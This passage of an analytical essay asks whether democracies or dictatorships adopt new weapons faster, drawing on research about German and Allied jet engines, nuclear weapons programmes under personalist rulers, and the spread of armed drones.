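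Jets probably saved labour, but less than the figures of 700 and 3,000 hours suggest. A Messerschmitt 262 needed two engines, which together took 1,400 hours, slightly more than one of the quickest BMW engines to build. Giffard also had to use bomber engines for the comparison, because by then the industry was not making powerful piston engines for fighters.

The cheap Jumo 004 needed an overhaul after 25 hours, while the Welland could run for 150. About a third of the German engines never entered service because of poor quality, and Giffard writes that "routine flights were often fatal". Pilots had to move the throttle gently or the engine could catch fire. If a pilot slowed down to land and then changed his mind, the engines might not speed up in time to keep him in the air.

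Budrass rejects much of this. He argues that the Jumo 004 was well engineered, with hollow turbine blades that shed heat effectively. He also thinks German engineers had good reason to accept short engine lives. A 1942 study found that the average Messerschmitt 109 on the Eastern Front flew for 65 hours before the Luftwaffe lost it, and the average Focke-Wulf 190 in the west for only 25. An engine built to last 150 hours would usually have been destroyed long before it wore out.

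That is a good defence of the 25-hour limit, but it doesn't show that the engine was ready when Milch ordered mass production. Budrass quotes an official who told Milch in May 1943 that the jet was more mature than any piston engine. A year later it still ran for less than 20 hours, and Junkers could not settle the design for mass production until June 1944.

The argument about scarce metals is weaker than the one about labour. *Early German gas turbine development*, a thread on an aviation forum, cites estimates that some 6,000 Jumo 004s used about 40 tonnes of nickel, while Germany consumed 9,500 tonnes in 1944. A forum is a poor source, and the total is small partly because Junkers had designed most of the nickel out. But even ten times as much would have been only about 4 percent of consumption. Germany could have found the nickel if it had given jet engines a high enough priority, but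 it gave submarines a higher one.

Junkers made many of its engines with slave labour in underground works in the Harz mountains, alongside the V-2 rocket. Giffard argues that Germany adopted the jet partly because it could make the engines in concentration camps. Budrass replies that nobody can make an engine this complex under death-camp conditions, since dying workers learn nothing, and that the prisoners on the production lines were treated less murderously than those who dug the tunnels. Giffard answers in *What is technical success?* (2018) that the study he relies on covers two firms that made no jet engines.

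Budrass has a different explanation for the sudden rise in output. From late 1943 the Luftwaffe concentrated on fighters and cancelled bombers, and in the middle two quarters of 1944 Junkers lost contracts worth almost 1.6 billion marks. The company moved workers to jet engines and built 234 in the second quarter and 894 in the third. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has much to do with a dictator's ability to decide quickly. But slave labour and a high tolerance for pilots' deaths let Germany field the engine in large numbers before it was reliable, and a British or American government would have found it much harder to do so.

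### Hitler's bomber order

The best-known story about the Messerschmitt 262 is that Hitler ruined it by insisting that it be a bomber. He expected the Allies to land in France in 1944 and thought the defenders had to beat them in the first hours, so he wanted about fifty aircraft fast enough to get past the Allied fighters and attack troops on the beaches.

Messerschmitt, the jet's manufacturer, told Hitler in September 1943 that it would make a great bomber, according to Hush-Kit's *10 myths you shouldn’t believe about the Messerschmitt 262* (2022). In November Messerschmitt told Göring that converting it would take about two weeks, though his firm had done little or nothing to prepare. In December Hitler asked for jet fighter-bombers by spring.

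Milch went on building fighters. The National Archives' *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944* (2014) recounts that in April 1944 officials gave Göring a plan to cut bomber production in favour of fighters, and he objected at once because he knew Hitler wanted bombers. On 23 May Hitler asked how many of the Me 262s could carry bombs, and Milch admitted that none could. Hitler raged at the officers and ordered that the aircraft enter service as a bomber first. The Allies landed in Normandy two weeks later, before any of the jets were ready to attack them.

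Price estimates that the order delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks. Hitler withdrew the order in September 1944, and the unit was ready for operations at the end of that month. The order still affected production in October, when factories made 65 of the jets as bombers and 52 as fighters.

According to Price, the engine caused the delay, not the bomber order. The engine was not fit for mass production until June, and by September more than a hundred fighter airframes were waiting for engines. Hush-Kit agrees that the bomber order was not the cause, but says there were enough engines for every airframe until about December.

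Budrass's production figures fit parts of both accounts. The 234 engines built in the second quarter were enough for at most 117 aircraft, at two per aircraft and with no spares. In the third quarter the Luftwaffe received fewer than 182 Messerschmitt 262s, which needed at most 364 of the 894 new engines. The rest had to replace worn-out engines and supply other jets. Engines were therefore probably scarce in early summer and less scarce by autumn, though quarterly totals could hide a shortage in a single month.

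The US Strategic Bombing Survey did blame Hitler's order for delaying production. Nearly every German manufacturer and general it interviewed after the war said the order had appalled him. But these men had run the programme, and Hitler was no longer alive to answer them. *Goering's Big Bungle* even suggests that Hitler helped the jet more than he harmed it, because he gave it top priority in late 1943.

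The episode still shows a weakness that many people expect of dictatorships. For almost six months, nobody told Hitler that the aircraft he was counting on could not carry a bomb. This did Germany little harm only because the engines were not ready anyway.

The jets had little effect once they arrived. The Luftwaffe accepted more than 1,200 Messerschmitt 262s, but never had more than about 180 with front-line units. On their best day, 31 March 1945, they flew 58 sorties and shot down 16 aircraft, less than 1 percent of the Allied force over Germany. One pilot recalled that his classroom training on the jet lasted an afternoon, and some of his comrades had flown only about a hundred hours in total.

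### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet turbojet designer Arkhip Lyulka began work in 1936. *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (Harrison 2004) uses the defence industry's archives to show how Stalin's government handled new ideas like his. Officials did not know which kind of engine would work, so they could not simply order one. Instead, designers proposed projects and competed for money from the army and the ministries. Harrison counts 12 major jet projects and six rocket aircraft projects between 1932 and 1946, and estimates that all of them together cost no more than about $10 million, while Germany spent about $200 million on the V-1 flying bomb alone.

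This was a surprisingly loose arrangement for a command economy, but it existed alongside terror. In 1937 the secret police arrested staff at the main rocket and jet institute for wasting state money on useless dreams, and some were shot. Lyulka escaped arrest. Within days of the German invasion in June 1941, the authorities stopped his work in favour of a rocket-powered fighter, a project that ended in disaster in early 1943. In May 1942 he wrote to Stalin asking to return to the turbojet, and was allowed to. By 1945 he had an engine ready for ground tests, roughly the stage Whittle had reached in 1939.

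After Germany showed that jets worked, the Soviet government took back control from the designers, set targets and deadlines, and began copying German engines. It built about 1,300 copies of the Jumo 004 between 1946 and 1948, according to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-10A*. In October 1946 it deported nearly 3,000 German rocket and aviation specialists to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet jet fighters, the Yak-15 and MiG-9, flew that year with copies of German engines, which were weak and unreliable.

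The Soviet Union got better engines from Britain. In spring 1946 it ordered Nene and Derwent engines from Rolls-Royce and hinted that a refusal would damage relations and Britain's hopes of buying Soviet timber. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* quotes him as saying "How mad we are!" at one meeting. But Britain was deep in debt, Rolls-Royce was confident that it could stay ahead, and the prime minister, Clement Attlee, approved the sale.

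A minister later told Parliament that the Nene had come off the secret list in the normal way, and that refusing a licence would have gone against export policy (Hansard, 1948). In 1951 his department gave the total exported as 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents, but Flight International reported that another official put the number of Nenes at 35.

Soviet engineers had copies of the Nene within 18 months. The MiG-15, designed around that engine, first flew on 30 December 1947 and reached fighter squadrons by October 1949. In Korea it was faster than every American fighter except the F-86. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told senators in 1951 that the Soviet version of the Nene was better than any American engine.

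In a later parliamentary debate reported by Flight International, a junior minister, R. A. Low, put Britain's 1946 lead over the Soviet Union at about five years. The Minister of Supply had said the sale cut that lead by about two years. Both men served in the government that had replaced Attlee's, so they had a reason to make the damage look large. Smithsonian magazine makes a stronger claim, that the MiG could never have competed for control of the air over Korea without a British engine. That may be true of 1950, but by May 1954 Soviet bombers were flying with more powerful Soviet-designed engines. Foreign help saved time, but the Soviet Union would probably have developed good jets without it.

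The United States had needed the same kind of help in 1941. It got Whittle's design as an ally and took about four years to put a good jet fighter into service. The Soviet Union bought a finished engine, the Nene, and took about three. The two systems can't be ranked by these times, because the Nene was much more mature than the engine General Electric received, and the Soviet Union was working in peacetime. But the times suggest that a late starter under either type of regime can catch up quickly if another country sells or gives it the technology. Such access depends on foreign relations, and in this case it didn't last long. By the early 1950s American officials were objecting even to British exports of jet airliners, because they feared that Soviet agents would get hold of the engines.

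Four countries, only two of which developed jets independently before 1940, are too few to estimate an average effect of regime type. Britain and Germany are the closest comparison, but they also differed in how badly they needed a new fighter and in the metals and piston engines they had. The cases do show that dictatorship was neither necessary nor sufficient for adopting jets early. Britain matched Germany's date with a democratic government and a much smaller production programme, while the Soviet Union came last under a dictator with more control over industry than Hitler had. In Germany, dictatorship most clearly affected how the country built its engines and what officers dared to tell Hitler, which adoption dates don't measure.

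## Nuclear weapons

A state that wants rifles or jet fighters can usually buy them, but no government is known to have sold another a finished nuclear bomb. Every nuclear power has therefore had to build its own, usually in secret and often with foreign help. The historical record includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, unlike the data on rifles and tanks. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons.

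When a state acquires nuclear weapons depends on whether its government wants them, whether its scientists can build them, and how long the work takes. Researchers have studied these factors separately, and regime type seems to affect them differently.

### What a programme has to produce

The hardest part of building a bomb is usually making the explosive material. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and weapons designers want about 90 percent. Enrichment plants raise the share, today mostly with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. Even a plant that wasted nothing would need about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium for that.

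Plutonium is the alternative to highly enriched uranium. It forms inside a nuclear reactor, and a chemical plant then separates it from the used fuel. A plutonium bomb needs a more difficult design, in which explosives squeeze the metal evenly from all sides. Most governments that have pursued nuclear weapons have tried both materials.

A ruler can order a nuclear weapons programme, but the programme also needs many scientists and engineers who work well together for years and tell their superiors when something has gone wrong. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory classes nuclear weapons as expensive but organisationally undemanding for the armed forces. The organisational burden falls on the laboratories instead.

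### Who starts a programme

Scholars disagreed about how democracy would affect a state's pursuit of nuclear weapons. Some expected democracies to be more restrained, because weapons programmes are harder to hide in an open society and protest movements can stop them. Others expected democracies to be keener, because the bomb has been popular with voters in countries such as India and France.

Testing either idea requires a date for the start of each programme. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguished between exploring nuclear weapons, actively pursuing them and acquiring them. Jo and Gartzke, in their *Codebook and Data Notes* (2006), date a programme from the year the country's highest decision-maker authorised it or, if that is unknown, from the year suspicious activity clearly increased. They date North Korea's programme from 1982, for example,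 because South Korean intelligence first reported construction at Yongbyon that year.

Singh and Way found no clear effect of a country's Polity score on whether it explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke found that democracy had a negligible effect, and Horowitz found no link between Polity scores and starting a programme. Kroenig, however, found a positive link between democracy and proliferation.

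The results may be weak partly because voters seldom take part in the decision. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers approved an atomic bomb without consulting the full cabinet, and Parliament heard about it only in May 1948. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) point out in *When Leaders Matter* that nuclear programmes are among the most secretive activities of any government, including democratic ones.

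Way and Weeks (2012) offered another explanation in *Making it Personal*, a draft of their 2014 article. They argued that earlier studies had put very different autocracies in one category, and that the governments most likely to want nuclear weapons are personalist dictatorships, where neither party nor army can restrain the leader.

One argument for why dictators seek nuclear weapons starts from their fear of losing power. A strong army would help deter foreign governments from overthrowing a dictator, but it would also give his generals the means to remove him. Scientists run a nuclear programme, and they are much less likely to stage a coup. A finished bomb makes invasion dangerous, and it makes even covert attempts to bring the government down risky, since nobody knows who would end up with the weapons. A dictator also has fewer people to stop him from paying for a programme. North Korea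 went on funding its own in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

Way and Weeks measured personalist rule with an index built from eight questions in political scientist Barbara Geddes's data on autocracies up to 1999. The questions ask, for example, whether high office depends on the leader's favour, whether the ruling committee merely approves his decisions, and whether he personally controls the security forces. The index classifies Stalin and Mao Zedong as personalist dictators, but not Khrushchev or the later Chinese leader Jiang Zemin. For later years, Way and Weeks used Joseph Wright's update of Geddes's classification.

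Most studies of proliferation control for whether a country has been in military disputes, because danger is an obvious reason to want nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks controlled instead for the number of neighbouring states, which affects how dangerous a country's position is but doesn't depend on who governs it. Personalist dictators get into more disputes than other leaders, so controlling for disputes would hide part of the effect of personalist rule, just as controlling for wealth can hide part of the effect of democracy.

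The data cover all states from 1946 to 2009, excluding each state after it acquired the bomb. By Singh and Way's dates for nuclear programmes, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 percent of the years they existed, compared with 2.1 percent for all other regimes. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 percent. Personalist regimes were therefore 2 to 3.3 times as likely to have a programme in a given year.

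The regressions give larger differences than the raw percentages. In the smallest of the four main estimates with Singh and Way's dates, personalist regimes had 4.95 times the odds of pursuing the bomb (95 percent interval 1.2 to 20). The other three range from about 5 to 11 times, and the estimates with Jo and Gartzke's dates range from 6 to 26 times. The raw percentages are a better guide to size, because these ratios overstate the difference most readers have in mind. An odds ratio tends to grow when a model adds a variable that predicts the outcome well, and these models include the number of years since a state last pursued the bomb.

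Non-personalist autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies. That would explain why earlier studies found little effect of regime type, because a simple comparison of democracies with autocracies combines personalist dictators, who are unusually keen on the bomb, with juntas and party committees, which are not. The personalist effect also held with country fixed effects, which had removed democracy's lead in Hariri and Wingender's data on conventional arms. But only countries that pursued the bomb at some point contribute to the fixed-effects test.

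A more serious weakness is that counting years gives extra weight to programmes that continue for a long time without producing a weapon. Singh and Way's updated dates have Libya pursuing the bomb from 1970 to 2003, so a single decision adds 34 years to the personalist total. To address this, Way and Weeks also analysed programme starts alone. Personalist regimes were 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely to start a programme in a given year, depending on the dates and controls, but only four of the eight estimates met the usual standard of statistical significance.

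There were only 17 starts with one set of dates and 15 with the other. Five of the 17 happened under Mao, Gamal Abdel Nasser in Egypt, Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, Kim Il Sung in North Korea and Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Jo and Gartzke do not count Egypt, because it never obtained the large reactor it needed for plutonium. With so few cases, judging one or two leaders differently could change the estimate a good deal.

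The published version of Way and Weeks's *Making It Personal* (2014) keeps the draft's main conclusion that personalist regimes are substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and reports that this holds when different programme dates are used. The percentages and odds given here are from the draft.

Some of the effect may come from the kind of person who becomes a dictator. Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 and found that those who had taken part in a rebellion were about 6.4 times as likely as others to pursue nuclear weapons. They think former rebels prize national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection and are more willing to take risks. Mao, a former rebel, told colleagues in 1958 that without the bomb others would not take China's words seriously.

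Fuhrmann and Horowitz count anyone who tried to overthrow a government as a rebel, which would include many personalist dictators. Their result held when they controlled for regime type and compared each country with itself over time, so rebel experience probably has some effect of its own. The category also includes some elected leaders, such as Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French against the wartime government at Vichy. He is an awkward example because Pierre Mendès France had already authorised the French programme in December 1954, more than three years before de Gaulle returned to power, but the finding holds without the French leaders.

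Threats and technical means matter under any government. Koch's *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014) analysed every country from 1939 and found that the strongest predictors of starting a weapons program were a nuclear rival and experience with reactors. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and concluded that even help with research reactors or training makes a state more likely to seek the bomb and eventually get it.

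### Who finishes

Nuclear weapons projects that began in 1970 or later have taken longer and succeeded less often than earlier ones, although the economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry would not find it hard to make nuclear bombs. Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) lists 17 serious projects, adapting Singh and Way's dates. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking between seven and eight years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, after about 17 years on average, and Hymans left Iran's outcome open.

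Hymans attributes much of this to how rulers treat their scientists. He uses terms from the sociologist Max Weber to divide states into two kinds. In a legal-rational state, rules and professional norms make it hard for politicians to overrule experts on technical questions. In a neopatrimonial state, power depends on personal loyalty to a "big man", who can interfere wherever he likes. The more he wants the bomb, the more he is likely to interfere, and his interference leads scientists to flatter him, hide problems and lose enthusiasm.

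Neopatrimonial rule is not the same as personalist dictatorship. Way and Weeks describe Stalin's Soviet Union as personalist but not neopatrimonial, because Stalin dominated a large and well-developed bureaucracy. The secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, oversaw the Soviet bomb project, but according to Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), its scientists controlled their own work about as much as those in the three democracies that built the bomb early. The historian David Holloway recounts that in 1949 the government cancelled a conference meant to purge physics of ideas it considered unsound, after a warning that the purge would endanger the bomb. A decade earlier, Stalin's police had sent a radar pioneer to a labour camp.

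China is harder for the theory to explain. Mao was hostile to bureaucracy and expertise, yet China tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of schedule and nine years after the project began, by Hymans's dating. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put scientific ability above political reliability. If Nie had only met the original target, the test would have come in 1967, after Mao had launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent scientists to work on farms and badly delayed the nuclear submarine. Hymans explains the Chinese case well, but if one talented general can cancel out the effects of neopatrimonial rule, it is difficult to refute the theory with any single success.

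Iraq is the standard example of a failed nuclear weapons program. Hymans reports that it spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Its scientists were enthusiastic at first, after Israel bombed a half-built Iraqi reactor in 1981, but distrustful and domineering managers wore them down. Lack of money cannot explain such failures in general, because the states that succeeded were on average poorer when they started than those that failed.

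The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used documents and interviews from Iraq and Libya and reached a different conclusion. In *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), a summary for Good Authority, she writes that neither country's ruler micromanaged his programme or even watched it closely. Iraqi managers concealed major failures and delays from Saddam Hussein, who knew that he wasn't hearing everything but had no institution that could check. Some of Libya's nuclear staff stayed away because of the commute, and others had second jobs to make up for poor pay. Laboratories were empty when the programme was supposed to be growing.

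Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans agree that weak institutions were the underlying problem, but in his account the ruler interferes too much, while in hers he can't find out what is going on. Her evidence is closer to the jet-fighter episode of 1943 and 1944, when nobody told Hitler for months that his new aircraft could not carry bombs. She also thinks Iraq was dangerously close to a breakthrough when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme, while Hymans thinks it was nowhere near one. If she is right, the war prevented an Iraqi bomb that weak institutions had only delayed.

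Many other programmes ended for reasons unrelated to mismanagement. South Korea gave up after the United States promised to protect it, and in 1975 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans new states from building the bomb. Brazil stopped in 1990 under an elected president who had made peace with Argentina over its nuclear programme. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Hymans argues that the treaty cannot explain the slowdown, because inspections were weak until the early 1990s and had missed Iraq's programme. His argument does not address the effects of alliances and air strikes.

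Koch's work provides some independent support for Hymans. She found that governments were more likely to decide to speed up an existing programme where the nuclear agency was more independent, and less likely where civilian control over the military was weak. A decision to accelerate doesn't guarantee an earlier bomb, but the finding suggests that giving scientists their own institution helps.

All five democracies on Hymans's list (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) built the bomb, as did five of the eleven autocracies whose programmes had either succeeded or failed. If regime type made no difference, all five democracies would be among the ten successes by chance about one time in 17. But Singh and Way count Australia as having pursued the bomb from 1961 to 1973 and then given up. With Australia added as a sixth democracy, the democracies would do at least this well by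 chance about one time in six.

The same list gives a rough idea of how personalist rule affects the outcome. Stalin, Mao, the Kim family, Gaddafi, Saddam Hussein and Syria's Bashar al-Assad ran six of the projects, and three of those succeeded, compared with seven of the other ten settled projects. Personalist rulers seem more likely to try to build nuclear weapons and less likely to succeed, as the theories of Way and Weeks and of Hymans together predict.

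If personalist regimes are 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely as other regimes to start a nuclear weapons project, but finish half of their projects while other regimes finish 70 percent, they are still about twice as likely to get the bomb. The finishing rates come from 16 projects, so this calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that a dictator's keenness could matter more than his programme's inefficiency.

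### How long the successful programmes took

The table covers the ten states that acquired the bomb. The first column of dates comes from Singh and Way's updated list and the second from Jo and Gartzke, both with the number of years in brackets. The North Korean acquisition date in the second column comes from Way and Weeks. The last column of numbers gives Hymans's durations.

| State (regime when the programme started) | Singh and Way | Jo and Gartzke | Hymans | Main outside help |
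|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (democracy) | 1942–1945 (3) | 1942–1945 (3) | 3 | British and Canadian research |
| Soviet Union (autocracy) | 1945–1949 (4) | 1943–1949 (6) | 4 | Spies in the American project |
| Britain (democracy) | 1947–1952 (5) | 1941–1952 (11) | 6 | Wartime work with the United States |
| France (democracy) | 1954–1960 (6) | 1954–1960 (6) | 6 | Little, though some scientists had worked on the wartime project in Canada |
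| China (autocracy) | 1955–1964 (9) | 1956–1964 (8) | 9 | Soviet equipment and training until 1960 |
| Israel (democracy) | 1958–1969 (11) | 1955–1966 (11) | 15 | French reactor and plutonium plant |
| India (democracy) | 1964–1988 (24) | 1964–1988 (24) | 10 | Canadian reactor, American heavy water |
| South Africa (autocracy) | 1974–1979 (5) | 1971–1979 (8) | 5 | American research reactor |
| Pakistan (elected government, then military rule) | 1972–1987 (15) | 1972–1987 (15) | 18 | Centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands, Chinese help |
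| North Korea (autocracy) | 1980–2006 (26) | 1982–2006 (24) | 29 | Soviet research reactor, Pakistani centrifuges |
| **Median, democracies** | **6** | **11** | **6** | |
| **Median, autocracies** | **9** | **8** | **9** | |

South Africa counts as an autocracy by Boix and colleagues' rule, because apartheid denied the vote to most of its men. Pakistan counts as an autocracy in the medians, because the army seized power in 1977 and ruled for most of the programme.

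Democracies finished developing nuclear weapons three years faster than autocracies by Singh and Way's dates, but three years slower by Jo and Gartzke's. The ranges are almost the same, from 3 to 24 years for democracies and from 4 to 26 for autocracies.

The reversal comes mostly from Britain. Jo and Gartzke date the British programme from October 1941, when Britain set up an organisation code-named Tube Alloys to work on the bomb. British scientists later joined the American project, and the United States cut off cooperation in 1946. Singh and Way use 1947, when ministers approved an independent British bomb. Both dates are reasonable. Counting from 1941 gives the time from first commitment to first test, while counting from 1947 gives the time Britain took on its own after learning a great deal from the Americans.

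The Soviet start date is also ambiguous. The State Defence Committee approved a small programme in February 1943, but the project became a top national priority only after Hiroshima in August 1945. Counting from 1945 instead of 1943 shortens the measured development time by about two and a half years.

It is also hard to say when a state finished developing nuclear weapons. Hymans treats India's 1974 nuclear explosion as the end of a ten-year project, while Jo and Gartzke use 1988, when India had weapon parts ready for quick assembly. They also record a gap in the programme between 1966, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi stopped it, and 1972, when it was authorised again. Pakistan conducted its first nuclear explosive tests in 1998, but by Koch's account it had produced highly enriched uranium and tested a device with no weapons-grade material in its core by 1983, and its aircraft could deliver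 a bomb by 1986. Under the definition of adoption as becoming part of a state's regular armament, the later Indian date is probably better, because a successful test doesn't mean that a state has a weapon it can use in war.

The classification of Pakistan's regime affects the results as much as the choice of dates. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, an elected civilian, started the programme in 1972, so Pakistan would count as a democracy under Hariri and Wingender's practice of recording the regime at the start. With Singh and Way's dates, that change raises the median for democracies from 6 years to 8.5 and lowers the median for autocracies from 9 to 7. Autocracies are then faster on all three lists, which reverses the result on two of them.

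The result is more stable when measured by adoption lag, counted from the first American bomb in 1945. With Singh and Way's acquisition dates, the median lag is 15 years for the democracies and 34 for the autocracies. Democracies still have the shorter median lag if Pakistan is counted as a democracy. But the lag includes all the years in which a state did not want the bomb or could not afford to try to build one. South Africa's lag was 34 years, although its scientists needed only five to eight years to build a weapon. France had no authorised programme for nine of its 15 years of lag.

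Foreign help made the programmes still harder to compare. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the American project relied heavily on British and Canadian support at the start. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb copied. Historians commonly think the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan from his job at a Dutch company, and his network later sold the technology to North Korea.

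Democracies often supplied nuclear technology to other states. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test alarmed the exporting countries, which formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Most states that started programmes after 1970 were autocracies, so it was mainly autocracies that had to get around the new controls.

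## Who acquired armed drones

Governments sell large armed drones but not nuclear bombs, so a state that wants drones depends less on its own scientists and more on finding a willing supplier. These aircraft fly for up to about a day, fire guided missiles or drop bombs, and return to base. The American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 are the best known. The cheap drones that Russia and Ukraine use up in huge numbers are a separate class. The United States tested an armed Predator in early 2001 and made its first strike with one that November, so adoption lags for this technology are measured from 2001.

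### What a buyer needs besides the aircraft

Crews on the ground control large drones by radio, and a direct link needs a clear line between the ground antenna and the aircraft. For a drone at 5,500 metres, the curve of the Earth limits that line to about 300 kilometres, and mountains can shorten it. To go further, the drone needs a satellite antenna and its owner needs access to a satellite. Chad's Turkish-made Anka drones have bulges for such antennas, which should let crews in the capital reach the far north, according to *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list of states with armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones from Drone Wars UK, a British group that campaigns for controls on these weapons. Belgium has sent two drones to Sicily and flies them from an air base at home.

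In 2021, Poland contracted to buy 24 TB2s, eight ground control stations, 12 data terminals, missiles and operator training for $270 million, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties*. That is about $11 million per aircraft, including its share of the equipment, missiles and training.

Gilli and Gilli expected these requirements to slow the spread of drones. According to Lawfare, they argued that large drones need far more infrastructure than most commentators imagine. Some buyers have had the difficulties they expected. Iraq received between four and eight Chinese CH-4 drones in 2015, and by 2019 crashes and maintenance problems had reportedly left only one working. Niger received six TB2s in May 2022 before it had finished training pilots and image analysts or building a base for the drones.

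But sellers can provide much of what the buyer lacks. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them in its war with Armenia that autumn, so soon that Turkish contractors may have been flying them. Poland leased American Reapers in 2023, and contractors operated them at first. A lack of infrastructure has therefore limited how well some states use their drones more than how many states own them. It also makes the seller more important, because the buyer needs its training, spare parts and missiles for years afterwards.

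### Two studies of who wanted them

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, compiled the first systematic data on which countries had drones, armed or unarmed. They found that acquisition depended on both a state's reasons for wanting drones and its means of getting them. Countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries would obtain the most sophisticated ones.

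Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than mixed regimes, which fall in the middle of the Polity scale. A regression that tests only for a steady rise or fall along the scale can miss this pattern. If 20 percent of democracies, 5 percent of mixed regimes and 20 percent of autocracies had a programme, for example, the regression would show no effect of regime type, even though mixed regimes were only a quarter as likely as the others to have one.

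Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies have different incentives. Elected leaders have an incentive to keep pilots out of danger. Autocrats may care more about control, since drones let a few loyal operators strike rebels without a large air force whose pilots might refuse or defect. Drone Wars UK counted 15 countries that had used large armed drones for strikes inside their own borders by early 2024, and 12 that had used them inside other states. Neither incentive gives one type of regime a general advantage.

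The later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), followed countries year by year from 1994 to 2019 and distinguished between pursuing armed drones and obtaining them. Regime type had no significant effect from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely to do each. They were over four times as likely as democracies to pursue armed drones, according to ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones*, and more than eight times as likely to acquire them, according to the researchers' article in Foreign Affairs.

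States that sought status were also more likely to pursue drones, so terrorism and other threats were not the only motives. Drone Wars UK thinks Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan, which bought drones later, may have done so for prestige, and it does not know whether either country's drones work.

The result for the first period rests on three countries. The United States, Britain and Israel were the only states with armed drones before 2011, and all three were democracies. About 57 percent of states were democracies on the Polity scale in these years, so three states chosen at random would all have been democracies nearly one time in five. With so few owners, a study would have had little chance of finding a significant effect of regime type on who obtained drones, even if there was one.

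The second period has more cases. Horowitz and colleagues count 18 countries that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019 in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020, reprinted in *Majalla*). Eleven bought them from China, and nine of those eleven were non-democracies in the year they first acquired armed drones. The only country to get them from the United States in those years was France, a democracy.

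These counts allow a rough check of the eightfold figure. At least three of the 18 new owners were democracies (France and two of China's customers), so at most 15 were non-democracies. If there were 15, about one non-democracy in five acquired armed drones, compared with about one democracy in thirty, which makes non-democracies between six and seven times as likely to acquire them. The odds ratio from the same numbers is about eight, so the published figure may be an odds ratio. It may instead come from a model that adjusts for wealth and other differences. The gap was large either way, but it is based on 18 countries.

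The two studies conflict less than they appear to. "Non-democracies" includes mixed regimes as well as autocracies, and the later study covers more of the years when China was selling armed drones.

### Why the United States held back and China did not

Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change after 2010 to supply. The United States had the best drones and plenty of interested buyers, but seldom sold armed ones, partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement meant to slow the spread of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest class, Category I, covers systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to a "strong presumption of denial" for requests to buy these systems. Category II covers systems that can fly that far but carry less, and members have more freedom to sell them.

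The Missile Technology Control Regime treats drones as missiles because, when it was created in 1987, most drones were either targets for missile tests, which flew one way, or surveillance aircraft that made very short flights. A Reaper can fly for many hours and lands like any other aircraft, but it exceeds the agreement's range and payload limits, so it belongs to Category I.

From 2015, American policy also required buyers to promise to follow international law and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. The United States could stop supplying parts and ammunition to a country that broke these rules. Even France at one point needed American permission to arm its Reapers, and it flew them unarmed from 2014 until late 2019.

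China has never joined the agreement. It says that it follows the guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below Category I. It also asks less of its customers. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, called it an advantage that China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies".

In 2013 the United Arab Emirates bought American Predators that the manufacturer had modified so that they could not carry weapons, according to *The Sky's the Limit* (Madhavan, 2025). It then turned to China for the Wing Loong, a similar drone that could carry them. Saudi Arabia also went to China after the United States declined to supply it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states*. By 2021 China had sold armed drones to more countries than anyone else, which *The Drone Dealer* (Binder, 2021) attributed solely to the American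 decision to sell only to its closest allies.

According to Madhavan's figures, which use data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China's customers had ordered about 415 armed drones by early 2025, not counting Ethiopia, for which no number is available. Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt ordered two thirds of them. Of these four, only Pakistan is a major buyer of Chinese arms in general. Western companies still win most weapons contracts in the Gulf.

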